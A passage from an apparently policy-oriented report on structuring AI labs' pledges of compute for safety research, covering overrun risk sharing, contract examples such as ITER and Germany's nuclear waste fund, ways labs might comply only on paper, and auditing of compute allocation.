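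A tax on chip sales at a fixed rate raises revenue in proportion to sales rather than need. The government could instead recalculate the rate each year by dividing the assessed need by expected sales. It would also have to have a law that reserves the money for safety research. Countries would still have a reason to free-ride, since a country that refused to impose the tax could attract data centres from countries that imposed it.

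## Sharing the risk that estimates are wrong

The 60, 25 and 15 percent shares settle who pays what if year 3 costs $300 million. If it costs more, either the labs have to pay extra or the researchers have to do less. When a pledge doesn't mention overruns, who bears them depends on the form of the pledge.

### Who bears a surprise under each form

Suppose the panel forecasts 300 units at $1 million each, but the work needs 400 units at an average of $1.25 million each. The actual cost is $500 million. Of the $200 million overrun, $75 million comes from the higher price of the 300 planned units and $125 million from the 100 extra units.

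| Pledge | Units delivered | Cost to the labs | Work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 240 | $300m | 160 units |
| 300 units | 300 | $375m | 100 units |
| 5 percent of compute, if the labs have the expected 6,000 units | 300 | $375m | 100 units |
| 5 percent of compute, if they have only 4,000 | 200 | $250m | 200 units |
| 5 percent of compute, if they have 9,000 | 450 | $563m | None, with 50 units to spare |
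| All of the assessed need | 400 | $500m | None |

A fixed sum again leaves the price risk with the researchers, and a fixed quantity leaves it with the labs. Under either pledge, the programme has to manage without the 100 extra units. Under a share-of-need pledge, the labs pay for those units too, provided the panel can revise its assessment during the year. If the assessment stays at 300 units, the pledge works like a fixed quantity until the next review.

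When labs pledge a share of their resources, how the risk is divided depends on how well the labs are doing. If investors lose interest in AI and the labs end up with 4,000 units, the researchers get even less than they would have from a fixed amount.

A lab that owns its chips is well placed to bear price risk, unlike a research programme that rents everything. When rents rise, the lab doesn't pay more for the chips it has pledged, although it gives up what it could have earned by renting them out. Its other chips also become more valuable.

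### Sharing in proportion to risk tolerance

The theory of how a group should share a risk comes from insurance. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, treated uncertainty as a commodity that insurers trade. He showed that a price could balance supply and demand, but that insurers who simply accept the price will not generally reach a Pareto optimal result, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. They have to negotiate to reach that result. In 1968 Robert Wilson applied similar reasoning to syndicates, groups that make a decision together and share an uncertain payoff.

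In the simplest case, the best agreement gives each member this share of any surprise:

share of member i = τᵢ / (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

A member's risk tolerance, τ, is roughly the largest amount of money for which the member would accept an even chance of winning τ or losing half of τ. A member with a tolerance of $1 billion would just about accept a coin toss that pays $1 billion or costs $500 million.

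The rule follows from comparing how much the last dollar paid hurts each member. If member i pays xᵢ and has a constant risk tolerance τᵢ, this marginal harm is proportional to e^(xᵢ/τᵢ). Two members can both gain by shifting some risk from one to the other in return for a fixed payment, unless the ratio of their marginal harms is the same whatever the size of the total bill. That ratio stays the same only if xᵢ/τᵢ rises by the same amount for everyone when the bill rises, so each member's extra payment must be proportional to its risk tolerance.

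Risk tolerance is hard to observe, but there is a rule of thumb. In interviews cited in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004), Ronald Howard typically found that top executives' risk tolerance was about a sixth of the book value of their company's equity. Suppose Labs A, B and C have equity of $30 billion, $24 billion and $6 billion. Their risk tolerances are then $5 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion, so they should bear 50%, 40% and 10% of any surprise.

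Under the same theory, if costs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a member would pay about σ²/(2τ) to remove the uncertainty. Suppose σ is $100 million and the research programme, which has little money of its own, has a risk tolerance (τ) of $50 million.

| Who bears the surprise | Cost of bearing the risk |
|---|---|
| The research programme alone | $100 million |
| Lab C alone | $5 million |
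| The labs, 60, 25 and 15 percent | $0.55 million |
| The labs, 50, 40 and 10 percent | $0.50 million |

Moving the risk from the programme to the labs saves almost $100 million, but dividing it among the labs in the theoretically best shares, instead of their ordinary ones, saves only about $50,000 more, which is less than the legal fees. The drafter can therefore use the same shares for overruns as for the base contribution, unless one contributor is very small or the possible overrun is very large.

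The rule assumes that members agree on the odds. If Lab B thinks an overrun is unlikely and Lab C fears one, both may prefer that Lab B take more of the risk in exchange for a smaller base payment. Wilson also covered such disagreements, but his main result needed a correction. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) showed that when beliefs differ, linear contracts (a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage) are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist.

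The theory also does not determine the fixed amounts. Buhlmann and Jewell point out that the best ways of sharing risk are often familiar ones, such as a fixed percentage of the pooled losses or a limit above which somebody else pays. But many different agreements satisfy the theory, and some of them involve large side payments. Buhlmann and Jewell also required the exchange to be fair to each participant in the long run. The labs would need a similar principle, because otherwise a lab could accept a sensible share of the surprises and still pay far too much in an ordinary year.

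### When the programme can control its costs

The biggest assumption is that nobody can influence the size of the loss. If the labs cover every overrun, the programme has little reason to avoid one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Researchers can launch larger experiments than they need or put off fixing code that wastes half its chip time.

Suppose better planning can save the programme x million dollars, at a cost of x²/200 million in staff time and delay. If the programme bears a share s of its costs, it keeps the same share of any saving, so it stops at x = 100s. With full insurance it saves nothing. If it bears all the costs, it saves $100 million for $50 million of effort, but it also bears the $100 million cost of risk from the table. The best share balances the two:

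s = 1 / (1 + σ² / (kτ))

k is what the programme would save if it bore all the risk, and τ is its own risk tolerance. With invented values of $100 million for both σ and k and $50 million for τ, s is one third. The net benefit is about $17 million, compared with zero under full insurance and a loss of $50 million if the programme bears all the risk. Under this formula, the programme should bear more of the risk when good planning saves a lot, and less when costs are volatile or it has little money to fall back on.

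Pooling can weaken the incentive further. In *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*, von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues (2017) calculate that when members share each other's losses, each must bear a larger share of its own loss as the pool grows to make the same effort to prevent losses. Larger pools do spread the risk more widely, so this is a reason for each lab to pay more of any overrun it causes, for example by sending researchers faulty chips, rather than a reason to keep contributors out.

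### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

Builders and their customers also have to divide the risk that estimates are wrong. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder receives an agreed sum and keeps whatever it saves. A fixed-money pledge puts the research programme in a similar position. A promise to cover the whole need resembles a cost-plus contract, in which the customer reimburses the builder's actual costs and adds a fee.

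A fixed price makes changes expensive, even though it seems the obvious way to keep costs down. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, model a customer who has to pay for the design before work starts. A more detailed design leaves fewer surprises to renegotiate later. A fixed price works well for a simple project because the customer can afford to specify nearly everything. A complex project is too expensive to specify that fully, so cost-plus does better because the two sides don't have to bargain over every change.

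Changes can be expensive even in routine work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis studied highway paving contracts and estimated that adapting the work after signing accounts for about 10 percent of the winning bid on average. That was much more than the distortions they found from bidders' private information and local market power. Alignment experiments are much less predictable than road paving, and even 10 percent of the labs' forecast would be $30 million.

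A safety pledge can combine fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. Running an established benchmark on 28 models is a well-defined job, so the programme can accept a fixed amount per model and keep any savings for other research. Researchers trying a new experiment may discover after a month that they need a different one. Reimbursing their actual costs up to a limit is probably better in that case, because a fixed price would encourage them to finish the promised experiment even if it had become pointless.

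### What long coal contracts did

American power companies have long bought most of their coal through contracts lasting many years. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports an average length of about 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s, with only around 15 percent of sales on the spot market. A mining company and a power company that sign for that long can't predict the cost of digging coal in the final year, so they need a way to adjust the price.

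*Price control in long term contracts* (Joskow, 1987) examined how a sample of long-term contracts set prices. Hardly any kept the price fixed. The vast majority either raised a base price by a formula or passed the supplier's costs on to the buyer. A law and economics journal published the study in 1988 as *Price Adjustment in Long-Term Contracts*.

On average, contract prices adjusted to major changes in the cost of supplying coal, which is good evidence that private companies can write workable long-term formulas. But Joskow also found rigidities that seemed to reflect economic conditions at the time of signing, and prices in some contracts tracked the market value of coal very poorly. A formula can track a mine's costs closely even when the market price moves differently. An AI lab that agreed in 2026 to reimburse a cloud company's costs could likewise be paying well above the market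 price in 2030.

### ITER: members who pay in components

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe carries about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 percent, but they mostly contribute components instead of cash. When the members divided the work, they assigned each component a value in a special unit of account. A member that delivers a component is credited with that value, whatever the component actually cost.

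Suppose two members each supply a magnet worth 100 credits, but one spends €80 million and the other €250 million. Both receive the same credit, and the second member has to cover the extra €170 million itself. This keeps the agreed shares stable, but it is close to the opposite of what Borch's theory recommends, because each member bears the unexpected costs of its own components instead of pooling them with the others.

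In 2010 the European Commission raised its estimate of Europe's construction costs from €2.7 billion to €7.2 billion, and EU governments then set a ceiling of €6.6 billion. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the estimated cost of the American share had grown from $1.1 billion to about $4 billion, although the share was still about 9 percent.

The fixed credit encourages a member to make its own components cheaply, but not to accept a design change that raises its costs and saves money for someone else. Such changes were common because components from different members have to fit together, and arguments about who should pay for them delayed the work. ITER later created a central reserve to compensate members for design changes. A late component also delays everyone else while the central organisation keeps paying its staff. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed a new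 schedule that would add about €5 billion to the cost and move the start of full fusion operation from 2035 to 2039.

ITER's members don't have to report what their components cost, so nobody knows what the reactor will cost in total. In 2018 a US Department of Energy official estimated $65 billion, while ITER's own estimate was about $22 billion.

The credits may not have caused all of this, since ITER is the first machine of its kind and might have cost as much if every member had paid in cash. The case still matters because AI labs may well prefer to contribute chip-hours. If the labs credit each unit at $1 million, every lab has a reason to supply compute efficiently, and a lab with high costs can't charge them to the others. But the labs would need a small shared fund to pay for changes that one lab's decision imposes on another. The auditor would also need a right to see actual costs,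 because otherwise the panel would have nothing to base its next estimate on.

### Germany's nuclear waste fund

Germany's nuclear operators once had an open-ended duty to pay for storing their waste. Such a duty is worth only what the company that owes it can pay. FÖS (2014), a German think tank that works on environmental taxes, warned that the operators might reorganise to escape their obligations, or go bankrupt, before they had to pay.

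In 2017 the state took over storing and disposing of the waste. The operators paid for this through a new fund called KENFO and remained responsible for dismantling their power stations. The draft law before the Bundestag set a base payment of €17.389 billion. An operator that added a surcharge of 35.47 percent would never have to top up the fund. An economics ministry ordinance, *Verordnung zur Änderung des Anhangs 2 des Entsorgungsfondsgesetzes* (2017), lists the amounts for each plant, such as €180 million plus a surcharge of €64 million for Gundremmingen A.

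The surcharge came to €6.2 billion and the total to €23.6 billion. *Delays and Deferrals in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Awawda and Wimmers, 2024) also gives an opening endowment of €24.1 billion, and the difference is probably interest the operators owed for the first half of 2017. According to the government's version of the bill in the Bundestag, the surcharge was for the risk that costs would rise or interest rates would be lower than expected, and the two payments together should cover the costs that experts then expected.

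That expectation came from a 2015 study by an auditing firm, which used the operators' own accounts. The study assumed that workers would seal a repository at Gorleben by 2098, but Germany has since ruled out that site. The state was supposed to choose a site by 2031. The company in charge of the search now expects to choose one between 2046 and 2068, and a report for the regulator gives 2074 as the earliest date. Meanwhile, the waste has to stay in temporary storage, in containers that are licensed for only 40 years and cost about €2 million each to replace.

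The fund has paid all its bills so far. It has paid almost €4.5 billion to the federal government since 2017, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *No reason to be afraid of the capital markets*. Its investments lost 12.2 percent in 2022, then gained 11.1 percent in 2023 and 9.4 percent in 2024, an average gain of 2.2 percent a year. That is below the 3.7 percent the fund originally aimed for, though it beat its target in several earlier years.

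KENFO also needs to have cash ready at the right time. Universal Asset Owners' *KENFO's 29% Private Markets Target Faces a €2.8 Billion Liquidity Test* (2026) describes a plan to raise the share of assets that don't trade on an exchange from 14.3 percent to 29 percent by 2028. The fund has promised €2.8 billion to investment managers, who can call for it on their own schedules. It also has to pay the waste programme's bills, which follow a different schedule, without any new contributions coming in.

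Awawda and Wimmers simulated 300,000 possible timetables to see whether the money will last.

| Scenario | Return the fund needs each year | Extra money needed at the end of 2024 if it earns 3.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The legal timetable | 5.56 percent | €11 billion |
| Delays in choosing a site | 5.91 to 6.35 percent | €18 billion to €29 billion |
| Delays, with one central store for the waste | 5.54 to 6.63 percent | €25 billion to €31 billion |

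At a 3.7 percent return, €11 billion to €31 billion at the end of 2024 was equivalent to about €9 billion to €24 billion in mid-2017. The surcharge would therefore have needed to be roughly 85 to 170 percent of the base payment instead of 35 percent.

The exact figures are uncertain. Awawda and Wimmers relied on the 2015 study because there is no newer one, and they think its cost estimates are probably too low. Assuming inflation of about 2 percent instead of 1.6 percent raises the return the fund would need if work is delayed to around 8 percent. But the fund falls short even on the legal timetable, which almost nobody expects Germany to meet, so a shortfall seems likely. Taxpayers would have to cover it, as they did in Britain, where the government put £10 billion into a similar fund in 2020 and 2021.

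The settlement solved the problem that FÖS had raised, because the operators no longer hold the money and would not take it with them into bankruptcy. The mistake was to fix the price permanently, using an old estimate based on the accounts of the companies that would benefit from a low estimate. In Switzerland, by contrast, operators pay levies that change as new cost studies come out.

An AI lab might offer a similar deal by paying once and owing nothing more. With a 35 percent surcharge, the labs would pay $406 million for year 3, $94 million less than the actual figure of $500 million. A drafter could accept such an offer from a lab that might not exist in five years. If the lab is likely to survive, the drafter would do better to keep the obligation open and ask for a deposit.

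### A clause for an overrun

Most drafters will want something between a fixed payment and an unlimited promise. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, divide large losses into layers, with a different party responsible for each. *An Industrial Organization Theory of Risk Sharing* offers a theoretical basis for this practice, including the points at which each layer should begin and end. The three labs could copy it:

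> The panel forecasts that the approved work will cost $300 million in year 3. The labs will pay the actual cost up to 150 percent of this forecast. Lab A will pay 60 percent of the labs' total, Lab B 25 percent and Lab C 15 percent. An independent trustee will pay the next $50 million from a reserve. If the panel expects the cost to exceed $500 million, it will postpone work in the order listed in the annex. No lab may release a model before the tests required for that model are complete.

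| Outturn | The labs pay | The reserve pays | Work postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250m | $250m | – | – |
| $300m | $300m | – | – |
| $400m | $400m | – | – |
| $500m | $450m | $50m | – |
| $600m | $450m | $50m | $100m |

At $500 million, Lab A pays $270 million, Lab B $112.5 million and Lab C $67.5 million. The reserve is empty, but the researchers have done all the work. They would bear any further increase.

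How often that happens depends on the forecast. With a normal distribution, the panel's standard deviation of 100 units and a price of $1 million a unit, the cost would exceed $450 million about 7 percent of the time and $500 million about 2 percent of the time. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 165 units and those chances would rise to 18 and 11 percent. Price changes would increase these chances further.

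The drafter should write the order of cuts before anyone knows which results will be embarrassing. The lab could cut repeat experiments and larger versions of finished ones first, and should cut tests for dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of customers' traffic last. Without the ban on releasing untested models, a lab that has reached its limit might welcome the cancellation of a test.

Two weaknesses remain. The first is that the programme pays nothing until the cost passes $500 million, so it has little reason to economise. The labs could instead pay 80 cents of each dollar between $300 million and $450 million, with the programme paying the rest. If the final cost were $500 million, the labs would pay $420 million, the reserve $50 million and the programme $30 million, which it could save or take from its least important work. The programme's one-fifth share is less than the third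 calculated earlier, but some overruns have nothing to do with bad planning.

The word "forecast" is also ambiguous if the pledge has an index clause. The 25 percent rise in compute prices lifts the forecast from $300 million to $375 million, so the labs' limit could be 150 percent of either figure, which is $450 million or $563 million. With the higher limit, the labs would pay the entire $500 million and the reserve would stay full. In the clause above, "this forecast" refers to the original figure, but a careful drafter would also write the limit in dollars.

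### Where the usual protections fail

A true-up is a later payment or refund that corrects a contribution once the actual cost is known. The labs might pay $300 million in advance and another $150 million after the audit, which is accurate but slow. If the second payment arrives a year late and the price of a unit has risen from $1.25 million to $1.50 million, it buys 100 units instead of 120, and the models it was supposed to test may already be in use. Quarterly true-ups reduce the delay but don't help if a lab has gone bankrupt or disputes the audit, so the pledge might require a deposit or a bank guarantee. Refunds give the programme another reason to use up its budget.

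A collar sets an upper and a lower limit on the contribution. Suppose the labs pay at least $200 million and at most $450 million. If the work costs only $150 million, the extra $50 million can go into the reserve. The upper limit makes the pledge affordable, and contributors will rarely sign without one. But it leaves work unfunded in the years when the need is greatest, because a discovery that doubles the bill may also make it more dangerous to cut research. The drafter can make an exception for emergencies that the panel declares, but then the labs will be less certain of the most they could have to pay.

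Unlike a true-up, a reserve makes money available immediately. To build a reserve of $50 million, the three labs could together set aside about $17 million a year for three years. It is most useful against a single bad year, because it would be empty if a second overrun followed. Money may also be the wrong thing to hold, because in a shortage like that of 2026, when short-notice rental capacity sold out, $50 million might not secure any chips. Part of the reserve could instead be held as options, contracts that give the programme the right to rent a certain number of chips at an agreed price.

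Some changes are too large for any formula. A reopening clause lets the parties renegotiate after a stated event or at fixed intervals, as many coal contracts do. It works best when both sides would lose from a breakdown. Researchers halfway through a two-year experiment can't easily move to another sponsor, so a lab could use the renegotiation to demand a smaller contribution. Vague triggers such as "a material change in circumstances" make this easier, because in AI the circumstances change materially every few months. A safer clause would name the event and say what happens if the talks fail:

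> Any party may reopen the cost limits if the panel's forecast for the next year is more than twice the forecast for the current year. The existing limits stay in force during the talks. If the parties have not agreed within 90 days, an arbitrator will set new limits, which may not be lower than the existing ones.

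## Preventing compliance on paper

A lab can contribute less without changing the terms of its pledge. It can deliver late, deliver something cheaper or count work it was already doing, and still truthfully claim that it kept the pledge. A drafter can rule out some of these moves with a single sentence, but outsiders can detect others only if they can read the lab's records.

### Opportunism and hold-up

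The economist Oliver Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". The term covers lying as well as disclosing only the convenient part of the truth. With a safety pledge, opportunism means using gaps in the wording, or information that others lack, to contribute less than the parties intended. Williamson thought that not everyone behaves this way, but that it is hard to tell in advance who will, so contracts need safeguards.

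Opportunism is most damaging when one side has already made plans around the deal. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for one publisher. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a lower price, a tactic economists call hold-up, and the printer will accept any price that earns more than the press's next best use.

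Suppose Lab A promises an outside research group 20 units of compute a year. The group hires 30 people and spends months writing software for Lab A's systems. If the lab withdrew, the group could find and use only 5 units elsewhere. Lab A can therefore reopen the terms, offer 8 units and expect the group to accept. The lab saves 12 units a year, worth $24 million at $2 million a unit. Before it hired anyone, the group would have turned down 8 units and looked for another sponsor.

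Klein and his co-authors expected firms to avoid hold-up by merging or signing long-term contracts. Merging doesn't help much here, because a safety team inside an AI company already belongs to the same firm as the people who control the chips, and it still can't sue its employer over a missed allocation. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no remedy when managers turned down its requests.

Managers are most tempted to divert the safety team's compute when compute is scarce. Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, almost $7 of revenue for each dollar. It also reported that customers wanted more compute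 than it had. A manager who used the safety team's chips to serve customers for a quarter could bring in several times what the chips cost.

### Cheap ways to keep a fixed pledge

Suppose the three labs promise 400 units over four years, without a schedule. A unit costs $2 million in year 1, and the price falls 30 percent a year.

| Year | Price of a unit | Cost of delivering 100 units a year | Cost of delivering everything in year 4 |
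|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00m | $200m | – |
| 2 | $1.40m | $140m | – |
| 3 | $0.98m | $98m | – |
| 4 | $0.69m | $69m | $274m |
| Total | | $507m | $274m |

By waiting, the labs save $232 million, or 46 percent, and still deliver every unit. The researchers do nothing for three years and then receive four times their planned annual compute, which they probably won't have the staff to use.

If prices rise, the labs instead have an incentive to deliver early. With prices growing 30 percent a year, delivering equal amounts each year would cost $1,237 million, while delivering everything in year 1 would cost $800 million. Labs that can choose the delivery dates can save money whether prices rise or fall, provided they correctly predict the direction.

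The other moves work even when the labs deliver on time. The table shows each one applied to a yearly pledge of 100 units or $200 million.

| Move | What the researchers gain | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying old chips: 100 million hours on A100s | 32 units | Reports count "GPU-hours" without naming the chips |
| Valuing credits at list price: $200 million at $6 an hour | 33 units | No price per hour, or a price that no other large customer pays |
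| Counting existing spending: the labs already gave 60 units a year | 40 more units than before | No figure for the year before the pledge |
| Relabelling ordinary work: 30 units of pre-launch product tests count as research | 70 units | Safety spending rises while the product-testing budget falls by a similar amount |

Each of these signs is a reason to ask for records, but none proves bad faith. Old chips are fine for small experiments, and a lab may have moved its product tests to the safety team because that team does them better.

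A lab may also want to give away surplus chips. As Gan notes, Anthropic warns in its filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Donating such capacity costs a lab very little. Researchers should accept capacity they can use, but the pledge should let them refuse any that doesn't fit their work.

Counting existing spending towards a pledge is the hardest of these moves to criticise, because a lab that promises to "spend 100 units on safety" may never have claimed that all 100 would be new. To rule this out, the drafter can add "in addition to the 60 units that the labs provided in the year before signing". The labs could then lower that baseline by cutting safety work just before they sign, so an average over two or three earlier years is safer.

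### Cheap ways to keep a percentage pledge

A lab that pledges a percentage of its resources can reduce what it owes by shrinking the base the percentage applies to. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute and pledges 5 percent, or 50 units. If it moves 400 units into a joint venture that rents the chips back to it, the base falls to 600 units and the lab owes 30. If it then interprets "compute" as research compute, which is half of the remainder, it owes 15, though it still runs as many chips as before. An outsider might notice that the lab's electricity use and compute spending keep growing while its reported base shrinks.

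A drafter can prevent most of this by including in the base every chip that the lab or its affiliates own or rent, and every chip that another company runs on the lab's behalf. The pledge also needs a rule for idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying how AI companies divide their compute, counts spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks as idle. In its example of a company's accounts, idle chips make up 7 percent of the total.

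The same example shows how much the definition of safety matters. Programs that check for misuse take 4 percent of the company's compute, and research with little effect on capabilities takes another 4 percent. If the company had promised 5 percent "for safety", it would have kept its promise only if the misuse checks counted. A safety category that has widened since the pledge was made is a sign of compliance on paper.

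Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about companies that use outside compute or misclassify capability research. They point out that both can happen without anyone lying, because staff who know what the measure rewards will gradually shift towards it. They recommend that each report state that the company is doing neither, which would make it harder for managers to ignore either practice.

### One company's accounts

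Anthropic has published more about its safety compute than most pledges would require. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Using one sample week in July, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute. For research that AI carried out, the figure was 12 percent. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it had counted that work as capability work.

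That rule is sensible and makes the 6 percent more credible, but Anthropic labelled the work itself, and one week is a small sample. Suppose a safety team uses 3 percent of research compute in most weeks and 15 percent in every fourth week, when it runs a large experiment. The average is 6 percent, but a company that could choose the week could report 15. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips and that the industry has no standard method, so two labs that both published "6 percent" might be measuring different things.

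The registration statement covers a longer period but doesn't separate out safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", plans it in total rather than by workload, and doesn't explain how it decides the split. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic gave no figure for safety research and warned that such research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers. An auditor would find no safety budget in these accounts to compare with a safety pledge.

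The two documents together suggest that the choice of base could decide whether Anthropic would have met a 5 percent pledge. If safety work used 6 percent of the $5.93 billion, that was about $356 million of compute in six months, or 4 percent of the $8.95 billion. Anthropic would then have exceeded a pledge of 5 percent of its research compute but missed a pledge of 5 percent of all its compute by about $92 million. This estimate is rough because the sample week fell just after the six months, and "internal use" may include work that Anthropic doesn't count as AI research.

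### How well AI companies keep voluntary commitments

The most systematic test concerns promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

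A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company that left them unprotected. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check most commitments than that companies break them. In the summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. But the index mostly grades safety practices, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a low grade.

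The most detailed review for 2026 comes from critics of OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company before letting it restructure in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) examined the results ten months later and found a mixed record. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no resistance. But the company had not yet appointed a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, with about two months left before the deadline. OpenAI had also promised to review its main safety framework at least once a year, but had not updated it since April 2025. A review can end without changes, so this isn't clearly a breach. The critics concede that much of the relevant information isn't public.

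Companies also change their commitments, or write in exceptions that they can use without breaking them. Anthropic loosened its responsible scaling policy in 2026. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the original policy as a promise to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that, under its 2025 framework, OpenAI might relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

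Companies' own progress reports also do little to show whether they have kept their pledges. Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, but the overview is arranged by theme, so readers have to piece together whether the company has met a particular commitment.

None of this evidence compares promised compute with delivered compute, but it suggests that companies revising their pledges is at least as great a danger as companies breaking them outright. A drafter can't stop a company from changing its mind, but can give researchers time to adjust by delaying every reduction until a year after the company announces it, and by barring the company from reducing any amount already due.

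### Delivery schedules, prepayment and escrow

A quarterly schedule removes most of the gain from late delivery, but it gives the lab less flexibility. If a new data centre opens six months late, the lab has to take chips from other work or rent them at the market price. Equal instalments can also waste compute early on, when a new programme has hired few people, so the schedule should start low and rise.

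The schedule needs a penalty, or a lab can ignore it and catch up later. Suppose prices fall by a fraction d each year. To remove the gain from waiting, a unit that arrives k years late has to become

1 / (1 − d)ᵏ units

With d at 30 percent, labs would owe 1.43 units for each unit delivered one year late and 2.92 for each unit delivered three years late. The labs that delivered everything in year 4 would owe 738 units instead of 400, which would cost the same $507 million as delivering on time. But nobody knows d in advance. A simpler rule is to make the labs pay cash for any unit they miss, at the market price on the due date or on the day they pay, whichever is higher. The researchers can then buy what they were owed, though the cash won't make up for the lost months.

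Prepayment better protects a research group against hold-up, because the group has the money before it hires anyone. But a group that already has four years of funding has less reason to finish the work, or to report honestly when an experiment fails.

Escrow is a compromise in which an independent party holds the contributor's money and releases it on agreed dates. In the hold-up example, Lab A gains $24 million a year by cutting the group's compute from 20 units to 8. If the lab would forfeit a $24 million escrow deposit by making the cut, the gain disappears. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the deposit costs the lab $2.4 million a year. Rebuilding elsewhere could take the group more than a year, and a larger deposit would protect it for longer.

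The main objection to escrow is that, as with a cash reserve, the money might not buy chips quickly enough in a shortage. The escrow holder could instead reserve chips with a cloud company in the research group's name. That is closer to what the group needs, but the lab then pays for the chips even if the group isn't ready to use them.

### Auditing the compute

Schedules and deposits deal with when a lab delivers. To find out what it delivered, somebody has to examine its records. Dean and Larsen propose a procedure for the whole of a company's compute:

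1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, chip type and dates. Research jobs also need an owner and links to the code and data, and the log records which jobs started which others.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, classifies each job with a mixture of AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much capacity was idle. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety.
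3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects. The company draws these at random, and projects that use more compute have a higher chance of selection.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Random sampling is surprisingly good at detecting miscategorized compute. If a fraction f of the compute in the non-capability category doesn't belong there, a random sample of n projects has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including at least one example.

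| Share of the compute that is mislabelled | Chance that 30 projects include an example |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 percent | 79 percent |
| 10 percent | 96 percent |
| 20 percent | 99.9 percent |

After a year of fortnightly samples, the auditor would almost certainly have drawn some mislabelled work, even if it made up only 1 percent of the total, but would still have to recognise it. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be alignment research, product development or both, and the auditor is unlikely to be able to tell which from a two-paragraph description written by the lab.

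Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be enough to tell whether a lab had cut its capability research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but it may not be enough to verify a small safety pledge. If the error is 6 percent of all the lab's compute, an auditor couldn't distinguish a lab that gave a promised 5 percent to safety from one that gave nothing. Auditing only the safety jobs would be more precise and cheaper, because the auditor could examine those jobs closely and would need only a total for the rest.

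Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. A provider could therefore confirm that a research group received its computing hours, but not that the group used them for safety work. An auditor's time is probably best spent checking how the hours were used, particularly since capability spillover was the unknown that did the most harm to fixed percentages in Gan's model.

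Besides paying the auditor, a lab has to have engineers maintain the logs and let outsiders see material that rivals would want. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and they will monitor its published measurements. Access doesn't guarantee that the public learns the results. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its warning that "some of the key findings" behind its conclusions about risk "were redacted". A lab can reasonably hide the details of an experiment, but the pledge contract should forbid it to hide the number of units or the auditor's verdict.

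A commitment can be narrowed to avoid intrusive inspection, as the 1963 nuclear test ban was. That year the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. The article argues that in AI monitoring, too, each additional assurance may expose valuable information, while limits on exposure leave doubt. It discusses monitoring between the US and China, which is harder than auditing one lab under a confidentiality agreement. But labs could still narrow their pledges in a similar way, by including only resources that are easy to count and leaving out the experiments on their newest models.

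### Publishing the work

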